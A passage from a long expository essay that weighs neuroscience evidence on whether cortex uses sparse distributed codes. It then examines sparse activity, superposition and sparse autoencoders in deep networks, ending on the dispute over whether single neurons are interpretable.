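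These results conflict less with those of Tang and colleagues than they appear to. The probes over-represent neurons that fire steadily, while the microscope barely detects steady firing at a few spikes per second or a drop below that rate. Both sets of results could be right about V1 if a few neurons respond very strongly to each image while many others raise or lower an already low firing rate. That fits the decoding test, in which the strongest responses contributed far more than their share of the information, but full accuracy still required the weaker ones. It only partly fits Numenta's picture of cortex, because an SDR keeps the strong responses and discards the changes in low firing rates.

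### Concept cells

The most famous examples of selective neurons come from patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that a neuron in one patient responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost none of the other pictures. Another neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons *concept cells*.

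These cells are very unlikely to be a local code, with one cell per person, although they look like one. An experimenter can show a patient perhaps a hundred pictures and record a few dozen neurons, so finding any cell that responds to one of the pictures implies that many cells do. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that a typical picture activates roughly 0.5% of the neurons in the region. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would then respond to between 50 and 150 of them. This is a sparse distributed code, with an activity fraction within Numenta's usual range.

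Concept cells may not be representative of the neocortex, because they lie in the medial temporal lobe. This region includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, neither of which is part of the neocortex. The hippocampus also has a special role in forming memories of particular people and events, for which keeping similar items apart is especially useful. In 2008, Florian Mormann and colleagues found that neurons in the lobe's parahippocampal cortex, whose structure is closer to that of the neocortex, were less selective than those in the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex. Tang and colleagues compare their V1 neurons to concept cells, but the two are alike only in how selective they are. A V1 neuron that responds to a certain curve in a certain place stops responding when the curve moves, whereas a concept cell can respond to both a person's face and their written name, which have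 no visual features in common.

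## Whether cortex uses sparse activity as a code

If only a few cortical neurons fire strongly at any moment, their activity is an SDR only when different stimuli activate different sets of cells and later cells respond to which set is active. Counting active cells tests neither requirement, and neither do the usual measures of sparseness. Ramos and colleagues point out that these measures give the same score to a code that picks its active elements at random and to one that reuses the same few for every input.

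Low activity can also have causes unrelated to coding. Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*, notes that responses may vary so much between trials that few cells fire on any one trial, and that brain state or an anaesthetic may keep firing rates low.

### Whether different stimuli activate different cells

In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (2021), Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno tested the first requirement on 12 existing sets of macaque recordings. They calculated their index in three steps.

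1. For each stimulus, list the responses of all the recorded cells.
2. Calculate the correlation between the lists for every pair of stimuli.
3. Average the correlations.

The index is 0 if the patterns for different stimuli are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Lehky and colleagues call it *pseudosparseness*, because a population in which the same few cells always fire most can look sparse without being a sparse code. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.98.

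If binary codes have 20 of 1,000 elements active, two unrelated codes share 0.4 active elements on average, which gives a correlation of 0. Two codes with a correlation of 0.59 share about 12. With a match threshold of 10, a typical pair of different stimuli would count as the same.

| Area and stimuli | Cells | Stimuli | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, gratings or natural images, two monkeys | 44 and 66 | 416 or 540 | 0.59–0.78 |
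| V1, artificial patterns | 24 | 157 | 0.74 |
| MT (motion), natural films | 45 | 200 | 0.62 |
| Inferior temporal cortex, objects | 122 | 110 | 0.64 |
| Perirhinal cortex, objects | 92 | 110 | 0.81 |
| V2, gratings | 37 | 8 | 0.70 |
| Temporal, parietal and frontal areas, shapes | 53–85 | 8 | 0.82–0.98 |
| The same three areas, locations | 62–83 | 8 | 0.59–0.94 |

Every value above 0.82 comes from a test with only eight stimuli. Some of these tests varied a feature that the area barely represents. For the parietal area, the value was 0.98 for shapes but 0.59 for locations, while for inferior temporal cortex it was 0.82 for shapes and 0.94 for locations. If the differences between stimuli hardly affect an area, its responses will be similar whatever code it uses. The larger sets give a narrower range, 0.59 to 0.81, which is still far from 0.

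The small number of cells matters less. When Lehky and colleagues drew smaller samples from their V1 data, the index changed little, although ordinary sparseness fell sharply. Another weakness is that some channels in the multielectrode recordings picked up several neurons at once. A channel with more neurons records more spikes for every stimulus, which raises the correlation. But the V1 set that was recorded one neuron at a time scored 0.74, so this can't be the whole explanation.

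Most of the correlation probably comes from steady differences between cells. Across cells in one monkey's V1, the average response to gratings had a correlation of 0.99 with the average response to natural images. Lehky and colleagues' model population, with realistic receptive fields and different baseline firing rates, had an index of 0.74. Giving every cell the same baseline reduced the index to 0.33. Much of the remainder arose because the stimuli covered only part of the range to which the cells could respond.

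Two stimuli can evoke highly correlated patterns and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose four cells have baselines of 40, 20, 10 and 2 spikes per second. Image A adds 6 to the third cell and image B adds 6 to the fourth. The two patterns have a correlation of 0.95, yet a reader connected to the last two cells could easily distinguish them. How easy this is depends on the size of the image-specific change relative to the noise, and a large constant baseline affects neither. Lehky and colleagues are right that a higher index means less information if everything else stays equal, but other things also vary in real recordings.

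Subtracting each cell's average response before calculating the index makes the index artificially close to zero, as Lehky and colleagues warn. After the subtraction, each cell's responses add up to zero across the stimuli, so the average correlation must be about −1/(k − 1) for k stimuli, even if the cells respond at random. That is −0.002 for 540 stimuli and −0.14 for eight.

A better test would show each image twice, subtract the averages, and check that the two responses to one image match while responses to different images don't. The imaging of monkey V1 described in the last section provides a partial answer. The average cell was strongly active for only 0.5% of images, so at most 0.5% of cells could have been strongly active for every image. The strongest responses must therefore have come from different cells for different images. But the microscope largely missed the low, steady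 firing that probably drives the index.

The problem with the index therefore casts more doubt on published sparseness values than on the idea of an SDR. Cortex could have a sparse, stimulus-specific code on top of uneven baseline firing, but the cells receiving this activity would need some way to ignore the baseline.

### High-dimensional responses

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues showed awake mice repeated images while recording about 10,000 V1 neurons. They kept only the part of the activity that recurred when an image was repeated, and split it into principal components, which are independent patterns of variation across the population, ordered from largest to smallest. The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n.

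This spectrum lies between two extremes. If the responses to different images were uncorrelated, the components would all be about the same size, and the code would be efficient but fragile. If a few components held nearly all the variance, the code would be robust but unable to represent much detail. With 2,800 components that follow the 1/n rule exactly, the ten largest hold about 34% of the variance, and the dimension formula used earlier for the ring of compass directions gives only 44 dimensions. Stringer and colleagues proved that if the components shrank much more slowly, the code could not be smooth, meaning that tiny changes in an image could produce large changes in activity.

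Such results don't rule out sparse coding, because dimension and sparseness are different properties. A random dense code can have a very high dimension, and an SDR whose overlaps reflect similarity could follow the 1/n rule. Some writers still treat the results as evidence against sparse coding. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, for example, cites recent studies as suggesting that responses in V1 are neither sparse nor low-dimensional. The spectrum does count against treating cortical codes as independent random draws, which the false-match formula assumes.

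The exact shape of the spectrum is still in dispute. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) found a similar pattern in macaques, though with only 166 neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* applied better noise corrections to the mouse data and found that the later components shrink faster than 1/n, so more of the signal lies in the first few. The number of images also limits the dimension an experiment can measure. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) notes that it was about 1,000 with 2,800 images but only about 30 with 32 images.

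Human studies disagree about how general the rule is. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) argues that the whole of visual cortex follows such a rule. In *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (2025), Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues used brain scans of eight people who had viewed about 10,000 scenes, and found that the rule fit most visual areas well but several higher areas poorly. They suggest that the code's geometry depends on what an area has to do. Neither result can settle whether the code is sparse. In Ghosh and colleagues' scans, for example, each measurement covers a cube of cortex a millimetre wide, which holds roughly 40,000 neurons.

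### Mixed selectivity

In prefrontal cortex, which helps plan and control behaviour, many neurons respond to combinations of a stimulus, a rule and a stage of the task. A neuron has *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if its response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes an analysis in which such neurons raised the dimension of the population's code in monkeys performing a memory task.

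Suppose one cell fires for feature a and another for feature b. No weighted sum of the two can pick out the cases with exactly one feature. A third cell that fires only when both features are present solves the problem, because a + b − 2 × (both) equals 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

The third cell is active in one of the four cases, while each of the others is active in two. Mixing features this way can therefore make activity sparser, but the benefit comes from the extra dimension. Such mixing also fits poorly with Numenta's requirement that every bit have its own meaning, since "both features during the second half of a trial" only loosely counts as a meaning.

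It is uncertain how common such cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in either area. By contrast, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) describes purely linear mixing as marginal in the recordings it reviews. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that fixed random connections only partly explain the mixing in one set of recordings. The network reproduced the mixing better when a learning rule rewired it, so these codes seem to be partly learned.

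The code for a stimulus can also change with the task. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) reports this for prefrontal cortex. A downstream cell that had learned a stimulus's code during one task might then fail to recognise the stimulus during another. HTM's sequence memory is designed to change its code in a similar way, using different cells for the same input in different contexts. But a downstream cell that has to recognise a stimulus in any task would need input from some cells whose response to it stays the same.

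### Energy as a reason for low firing

Neurons use energy on every spike, mostly to pump out the charged atoms that flow in when the neurons signal. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up these energy costs for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* and predicted that an energy-efficient brain would use distributed codes with at most 15% of neurons active at once.

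*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives a stricter estimate for people. It starts from how much glucose the human cortex consumes and subtracts the energy used for everything except spikes, such as basic upkeep and maintaining cells' resting voltage. The remainder, about 13% of the total, is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, then only 1 neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, provided all the others stay silent.

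If spikes are assumed to use little energy, the average rises to 0.94 spikes per second, or about 1 neuron in 53 strongly active at once. For strongly driven visual cortex, which uses more energy than most areas, Lennie estimates that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63 neurons are strongly active. These figures are rough, but they make it very unlikely that a large share of human cortex ever fires strongly at the same time.

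A more recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025), reports that spikes use less energy than the classic budgets assumed, while recycling at synapses may use more. Lower energy use by spikes wouldn't change Lennie's conclusion much. In that estimate, about 40% of the energy used per spike goes to sending it through the cell, and most of the rest goes to its effects on other cells. Even if sending it took no energy, the budget would allow only about 0.27 spikes per second, or 1 strongly active neuron in 190.

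Energy limits could therefore explain low firing even if sparseness had no benefit for coding, but they don't determine which neurons fire. The same amount of energy could support every neuron firing once every six seconds, or the same 1 in 312 neurons firing constantly, and neither would be a useful SDR. Lennie nevertheless thinks the two explanations are connected. If spikes use a lot of energy, the most efficient way to represent a given number of things is to activate about 1% to 4% of neurons, which is close to what Barlow proposed for other reasons. Energy limits may have led evolution towards an SDR, but low energy use alone isn't evidence that cortex uses one.

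An experiment with hungry mice complicates the energy explanation. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022) found that V1 neurons in food-restricted mice fired about as often as usual but used less energy on the currents that trigger spikes. The neurons also became less selective for the angle of a line. This suggests that firing rates don't simply follow the energy supply, though it doesn't refute the energy budgets, which concern how much activity the brain can sustain over a lifetime.

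### Whether the cortex tries to be sparse

If sparseness is a goal of cortical processing, disrupting that processing should make activity denser. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) tested this with anaesthesia. In the paper's sparse-coding model, units compete to represent an image, and weakening the connections between them lets more units become active. Light anaesthesia seems to disrupt such connections in the cortex while leaving most of the input from the eyes intact. But when the researchers showed a film to three rats, V1 activity became sparser as the anaesthesia deepened.

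This result is harder to dismiss than the same paper's data on young ferrets in the last section, but it has a simpler explanation. Anaesthesia also lowered the overall firing rate. If a neuron fires one spike in 10% of time bins and none in the rest, its sparseness on the usual index is about 0.90. Halving its rate raises the index to 0.95 without changing the code. The result does show that an index can rise while the brain is working less well, so a high value alone isn't a sign of good coding.

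Sparse activity is useful partly because learning about one item changes few of the connections that other items use. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that *silent synapses* and inhibitory cells can provide the benefits of a sparse code, including fast learning and a large memory, without very sparse activity. Silent synapses are connections that have no effect until learning switches them on. A cell with only a few working synapses ignores most of its input, so less of that input can interfere.

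Lund University's announcement of this work makes a stronger claim than the paper does. It quotes Henrik Jörntell, one of the paper's two authors, as saying that earlier findings of a sparse coding mechanism "are wrong". The paper calls the experimental support questionable, which is more reasonable, because an alternative mechanism shows only that the brain could manage without sparse codes.

### Dendrites as detectors of overlap

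The brain can use SDRs only if its cells can respond to overlap. The best candidates for detecting overlap are the dendrites of *pyramidal cells*, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Most of these cells' synapses are so far from the cell body that one active synapse has almost no effect there. But if about 8 to 20 nearby synapses are active together, the dendrite produces an *NMDA spike*, a large local voltage change. Ahmad and Hawkins cite measurements showing that the synapses usually have to lie within 20 to 300 micrometres of each other and become active within 1 to 5 milliseconds of each other. The spike can then keep the cell closer to firing for 50 to 200 milliseconds.

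This is close to the detector in the earlier calculations, which responds when enough of its connections are active. A pyramidal cell with 10,000 synapses could have over 100 such clusters, each of which might recognise a different pattern. The physiology is good evidence that the cortex has the components needed to detect overlap. It doesn't show that the inputs in a cluster belong to a learned pattern, or that cells normally use NMDA spikes to recognise patterns.

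Ahmad and Hawkins go further and claim that their equations predict the threshold of 8 to 20. Their paper cites the measured range in its introduction, so the prediction did not come first, which makes the match less impressive. The predicted threshold also depends on the error rate one tolerates. With 10,000 cells, 3% of them active, and 30 synapses on a dendrite, a threshold of 8 gives a false match about once in 500,000 random patterns, and a threshold of 20 gives one about 4 times in 10^24. Any tolerated error rate between those two would give a threshold within the measured range and so count as a successful prediction.

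The measured range also fits cortical activity that isn't very sparse. The table shows the lowest threshold that keeps the same dendrite's false matches rarer than 1 in 400,000.

| Cells active | Lowest threshold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6 |
| 3% | 8 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 20% | 18 |

Thresholds of 8 to 20 would therefore work for activity fractions from about 3% to 20%. Agreement with the measured range makes the model plausible but is not independent evidence that the cortex uses very sparse codes.

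Longer stretches of dendrite give a better argument for sparseness. If a segment has 300 synapses, the top of Ahmad and Hawkins's range, and 3% of cells are active, an average of nine synapses will be active by chance. A segment with a threshold of 8 would then respond to about two thirds of random patterns. With 0.5% of cells active, it would respond to about 1 in 9,000. If real segments have hundreds of synapses and such low thresholds, they can recognise particular patterns only when activity is very sparse.

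The short time window makes sparsity easier to achieve, because almost any population with low firing rates is sparse over 5 milliseconds. But for the active set to work as a code, a stimulus has to make many of the same cells fire within the same few milliseconds each time. Recordings that count spikes over a second can't show whether this happens.

### Making mice respond to chosen cells

Researchers can test the effect of a few cells directly by making neurons sensitive to light and aiming a laser at chosen cells. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, did this in the upper layers of mouse barrel cortex. They first trained mice to lick for sugar water when a broad flash activated many neurons. They then targeted groups of 200 neurons, and later groups as small as five, while a microscope recorded which cells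 responded.

The mice began to detect the stimulation when about 14 neurons were active, and their performance was near its maximum at 37. They licked on 88% of trials when the laser targeted 200 neurons and on 11% when there was no stimulus. Stimulation also suppressed neighbouring cells, so the mice weren't simply detecting a large wave of activity that spread from the targets.

Dalgleish and colleagues say that this sensitivity supports the sparse coding hypothesis. It supports the claim that a few cells can affect behavior, which a sparse code requires. But the groups were arbitrary and the correct response was the same for all of them, so a mouse could have used the number of active cells and ignored which ones they were. The mice also had extensive training, and their threshold fell as they learned, so the threshold of 14 cells is not a fixed property of normal perception.

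Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, tested whether it matters which cells are stimulated. They found neurons in mouse V1 that preferred either vertical or horizontal stripes and trained mice to respond differently to the two. When they stimulated cells that preferred one orientation, the mice gave the response they had learned for it, even with no stripes on the screen.

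In a separate group of mice without this training, Marshel and colleagues stimulated about 30 tuned cells at a time and compared the effect with that of stimulating random groups of the same size. The tuned groups tended to activate other cells with the same preference. The analysis excluded neurons close to a target, since the laser might have hit them directly. This spread of activity resembles an associative memory completing a stored pattern from part of it, and is the best evidence in either experiment that the identity of the active cells matters to the rest of the cortex.

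This still does not show that the mice read an SDR. With only two choices, a mouse could have compared the total activity of vertical-preferring cells with that of horizontal-preferring cells. This comparison would work equally well with a dense code and requires neither a match threshold nor a particular set of cells.

In Medical Xpress' *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice's minds* (2019), Karl Deisseroth, who led the work, asks why animals don't hallucinate constantly if "just 20 or so" neurons can create a perception. One possible answer, from the mathematics of SDRs, is that random activity would hardly ever switch on enough cells from one particular pattern. But ordinary inhibition could also filter out noise, plausibly through the suppression that Dalgleish and colleagues observed.

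### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A variant of these experiments could directly test whether cells respond to overlap. Researchers would train a mouse to lick when they stimulate one group of 40 cells and not to lick when they stimulate another group of 40. They would then test new groups of 40 that contain 0, 10, 20 or 30 cells from the first group. Dalgleish and colleagues' mice reached their best performance with 37 active cells, so if only the number of active cells matters, the mouse should lick equally often for every new group. If it matters which cells are active, the mouse should lick more as the overlap with the first group increases.

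A steep rise at some overlap wouldn't prove that dendrites apply a match threshold, because a cell that adds up its inputs, followed by a yes-or-no decision, would produce a similar curve. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to image dendrites at the same time and check whether 12 active inputs produce an NMDA spike when they share a branch but not when they are spread across the cell.

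A second experiment would use natural images, because animals can learn to use artificial patterns that the cortex never normally produces. While a mouse tells similar images apart, researchers would change the activity of only those cells that count as inactive in an SDR.

| Change | If the cortex uses an SDR | If weak responses also carry the code |
|---|---|---|
| Silence weakly active cells | little effect | accuracy falls |
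| Return suppressed cells to their resting rate | little effect | accuracy falls |
| Silence the few most active cells | accuracy falls sharply | accuracy falls somewhat |

Energy limits are compatible with either column, since they restrict how much the cortex fires but not how it uses the spikes. The experiment would be difficult because the laser would have to reach the right cells within milliseconds, before their activity had spread, and silencing them would change how their neighbours fire. Researchers would also need a control that silences random cells with the same total number of spikes.

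In the decoding test in monkey V1, the strongest 0.5% of responses gave about half of the full accuracy, which suggests a benchmark for silencing experiments. If researchers silenced all the weaker responses and an animal lost much less than half its accuracy, that would be good evidence that the cortex relies mainly on its few most active cells.

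## Sparse activity inside ordinary deep networks

Researchers can silence every weakly active unit in an artificial network with a few lines of code, whereas doing the same to cells in an animal's cortex would be extremely hard. They have run versions of this experiment on dozens of language models. They can also read every unit exactly, which avoids the problems with electrodes and microscopes. Most of these networks had no rule or penalty that favours sparse activity, so if they become sparse anyway, learning may tend to produce sparse codes.

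### Units that fall silent during training

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part takes the vector for one token, computes a weighted sum for each of several thousand hidden units, usually called neurons, and applies an activation function to each sum. It then combines the results into a new vector of the original length. The classic activation function, ReLU, keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to 0.

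*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counted how many hidden units were active, meaning above zero, in T5-Base, a Google language model with 3,072 hidden units per layer. Before training, about half of the units were active for any token, because random weights make positive and negative sums equally likely. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 units per layer. Individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%, and the first few and last few were usually denser than the middle ones. An image model trained in the ordinary way had 6.3% of its units active after training.

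A low average could mean that the same few units are always on. To check, Li and colleagues recorded which units were active in a trained T5 model across 409,600 tokens. In the first layer, a few units were active for around half of the tokens, but 93.5% were active for less than a tenth of them, and every unit was active at least once. So the active set changes with the input, as an SDR requires, though the network uses its units unevenly.

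Li and colleagues tested whether this sparsity arises because text and images have a simple underlying structure, which the network captures with a few units at a time. They trained image models with random labels, or with random pixels in place of photographs, and every layer still ended with fewer than 10% of its units active. When they used an endless supply of random images and labels, which no network could memorise, some middle layers ended with 10% to 20% of their units active, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

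Li and colleagues favour the explanation that sparsity arises from the way training begins. A unit with activity a and outgoing weights v adds a × v to the layer's output. At first v is random and unrelated to the right answer, so on average this contribution adds ½a²‖v‖² to the squared error. Training reduces the error, so it pushes a down. They proved a version of this for the two most common error measures. The proof covers only the first steps, because v soon comes to depend on the data, but in practice the share of active units kept falling for a while before levelling off.

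In the experiments with nonsense, networks became sparse without learning anything useful, so low activity alone is poor evidence that cortex uses a meaningful code.

### Zeros and near-zeros

Some recent language models still produce exact zeros. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the share of hidden units that were zero in two models that use squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output. In Nemotron-H-8B, which has eight billion parameters, the share was 92.7% for an average token. In Modded-NanoGPT, which has 162 million, it rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

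Most current models use smoother functions. SiLU multiplies the sum z by 1/(1 + e^−z). GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Both multipliers approach zero as z becomes more negative but never reach it, so the output is exactly zero only when z = 0.

| Sum z | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
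| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.86 | 3.00 |

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes the preference for smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU to their finer control over how a unit responds. These functions also help learning because they let a little training signal through when a unit's sum is negative, whereas ReLU blocks it for that input.

Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral use a design called SwiGLU, as *Prox* (2026) explains. Each unit computes two sums, u and g, and its activity is u × SiLU(g). The activity is small when either factor is small, but it can also be strongly negative because u can have either sign.

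Going back to exact zeros may make a model perform worse. When Li and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in their image model, accuracy fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. But *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that switching a language model from SiLU to ReLU late in training produced about 80% zeros but left the model unable to compete with the original. Choosing between the two functions at random during training largely solved this problem.

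### Silencing the weakest units

Even if a model's values are never exactly zero, researchers can still test how many of the smaller ones matter. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* describes a simple way to do this. For each token, the researchers keep just enough of the largest values in a layer to make up a chosen share of the layer's total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. They then lower that share until the model's average score on a set of standard tasks drops by 1%.

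| Model | Values it can lose | After training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 52% | 62% |

These figures are for the product of the two factors. The gate alone, SiLU(g), tolerates less sparsity, 53% in the basic Gemma 3 27B. That fits the design, since a unit with a large gate value can still contribute almost nothing if the other factor is near zero.

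The largest basic model needs about the strongest 25% of its values to keep 99% of its score. That is close to the 30% to 40% of responses in the decoding test on monkey V1, but the tests differ too much for the match to mean much.

How sparsity varies across layers depends on the model and the measure. T5 had its fewest active units in the middle layers. In a language model that writes by gradually refining a whole passage, the first and last layers could have the most units silenced without much harm to performance.

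inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a related test on 23 open models, allowing the prediction error to rise by 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of units a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. The *number* of units rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many. "Larger models are sparser" is therefore true of the percentage only. Li and colleagues had seen the same thing in T5, where wider layers had a smaller share of active units but more of them.

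21.5% is not sparse by HTM's standards. The surviving units also kept their exact strengths, as in the monkey test, so these results don't show that knowing which units are active would be enough.

### Sparse units from noisy training

Adding noise during training can make a network's activity much sparser. Bricken describes experiments, first published with colleagues in 2023, on networks with a single layer of 10,000 ReLU units. The networks learned to reconstruct or classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In each training step, the network received an image with random noise added and was trained to produce the correct output for the clean image.

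With this noise, each unit does best if it responds to a specific pattern, so that a real signal stands out. It should stay well below its threshold when that pattern is absent and rise far above it when the pattern appears, so that noise can't switch it on or off.

To see how strong the second effect is, suppose the noise in a unit's sum has a standard deviation of 1. If the clean sum is 0, noise switches the unit on half of the time, and the unit passes on 0.40 of spurious activity on average. If the clean sum is −2, noise switches it on 2.3% of the time and the average falls to 0.0085, which is 47 times less. The network can lower the clean sum for all inputs at once by lowering the unit's bias, a constant added to every sum.

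As this reasoning suggests, networks trained with more noise had more negative biases and sparser activity, though they took longer to train. In networks trained on raw pixels, many units came to detect stripes at a particular place and angle, or a spot with a contrasting surround. These patterns resemble the receptive fields of cells in V1 and the retina, although the training objective did not specify them.

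When the researchers gradually reduced the noise to zero, the networks stayed highly sparse and performed about as well as networks trained without noise. Some that had trained with moderate noise did slightly better.

Real neurons are noisy, and Bricken suggests that this noise may help explain sparse activity in the brain. The idea is plausible and resembles the explanation for T5, where a unit with random outgoing weights is itself a source of noise. But the evidence comes from shallow networks on small pictures, and the energy limits described in the last section are a rival explanation for sparse activity in cortex.

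### Superposition

So far, "sparse" has described the units, but a vector can also hold sparse information when all its elements are active. If each feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, a vector with d elements has room for d features. *Superposition* makes room for more by letting the directions overlap.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120° apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

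f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the vector, with negative results set to zero. Any two different directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature reduces the reading for the others.

| Active features | Vector | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
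|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, and 2 at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, its reading is exact. When two are active, the readings are too low, and a weak feature can vanish. When all three are active, nothing remains. If each feature is active for 2% of inputs, independently of the others, only 2% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each is active for half of the inputs.

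Longer vectors can represent many more features. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/64 in size. Suppose a vector of this length represents 100,000 features, 40 of them are active at full strength, and a reading above 0.5 counts as active. Interference then adds an error of about 0.1 to each reading, and only about one vector in 50 has an inactive feature that passes the threshold. With 1,000 features active, the typical error is 0.5 and about 15,000 inactive features pass. A union of SDRs also fails when too many codes share one vector.

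Superposition is most plausible in the *residual stream*, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer. In Gemma 3 27B, this vector has 5,376 elements, and 1.33 million hidden units across 62 layers add their results to it. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the stream needs superposition but the hidden units do not, because there are far more of them and superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

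### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If a dense vector h is a sum of a few feature directions, a suitable tool might find them. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this in two steps:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz

The code z usually has many more elements than h. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and ĥ is the approximate reconstruction of h. Training on many vectors from the network adjusts W, b and D to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest elements. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity* that this approach descends from Olshausen and Field's method for image patches. The main change is that a single calculation replaces the search for the best coefficients.

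That shortcut loses accuracy, as the three spokes show. When features 1 and 2 are both fully active, a search over positive coefficients finds the right strengths, 1 and 1, because they rebuild the vector with the least total activity. But no single weighted sum followed by ReLU can give the right strength for a feature both when it is active alone and when it is active with either of the others.

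The tool finds many recognisable features. When Anthropic (2023) applied it to a small language model, the features included ones for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences. Forcing the Arabic feature to a high value made the model produce Arabic text.

| | SDR in HTM | Code from a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Active elements | few | few |
| Values | 0 or 1 | graded |
| Related inputs | overlap, if the encoder is good | overlap where they share features |
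| Who uses it | the system itself, for learning and prediction | researchers, who compute it afterwards |

The biggest difference is in the last row. The language model computes with h and does not use z, so finding a sparse z shows only that a sparse code can approximately describe the model's activity, not that the model runs on SDRs.

The overlaps also depend on choices the researchers make, such as the number of elements in the code. With 512 elements, the small model's code had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 elements, it had three, including one for base64 strings that encoded ordinary text. Two base64 strings that shared an active element in the shorter code might therefore share none in the longer one.

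Some concepts don't fit a single direction. The angle of a curve, for example, varies around a circle. Fel and colleagues made artificial data from known shapes like this. An ordinary sparse autoencoder split each shape across many elements, and its best match recovered about 53% of the shape's variance. Versions that switch whole groups of elements on and off recovered 93% to 97%.

Adding a suitable vector to a model's activity can steer the model towards a task. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. This is a more basic reason for caution about turning activity into 0s and 1s, which would discard the strength that distinguished the tasks.

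### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. Anthropic cites the standard example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition could explain this, because features that share directions also share neurons.

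In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped make the original case for superposition and now thinks it rested on a misreading of the evidence. Almost no units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the network had units for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than units that combined unrelated things.

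In language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". In early checks on Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. When a pole seemed to mix functions, one had often developed from another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

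The 90% figure is rough because, as Cammarata says, it depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job. Counting poles also makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles.

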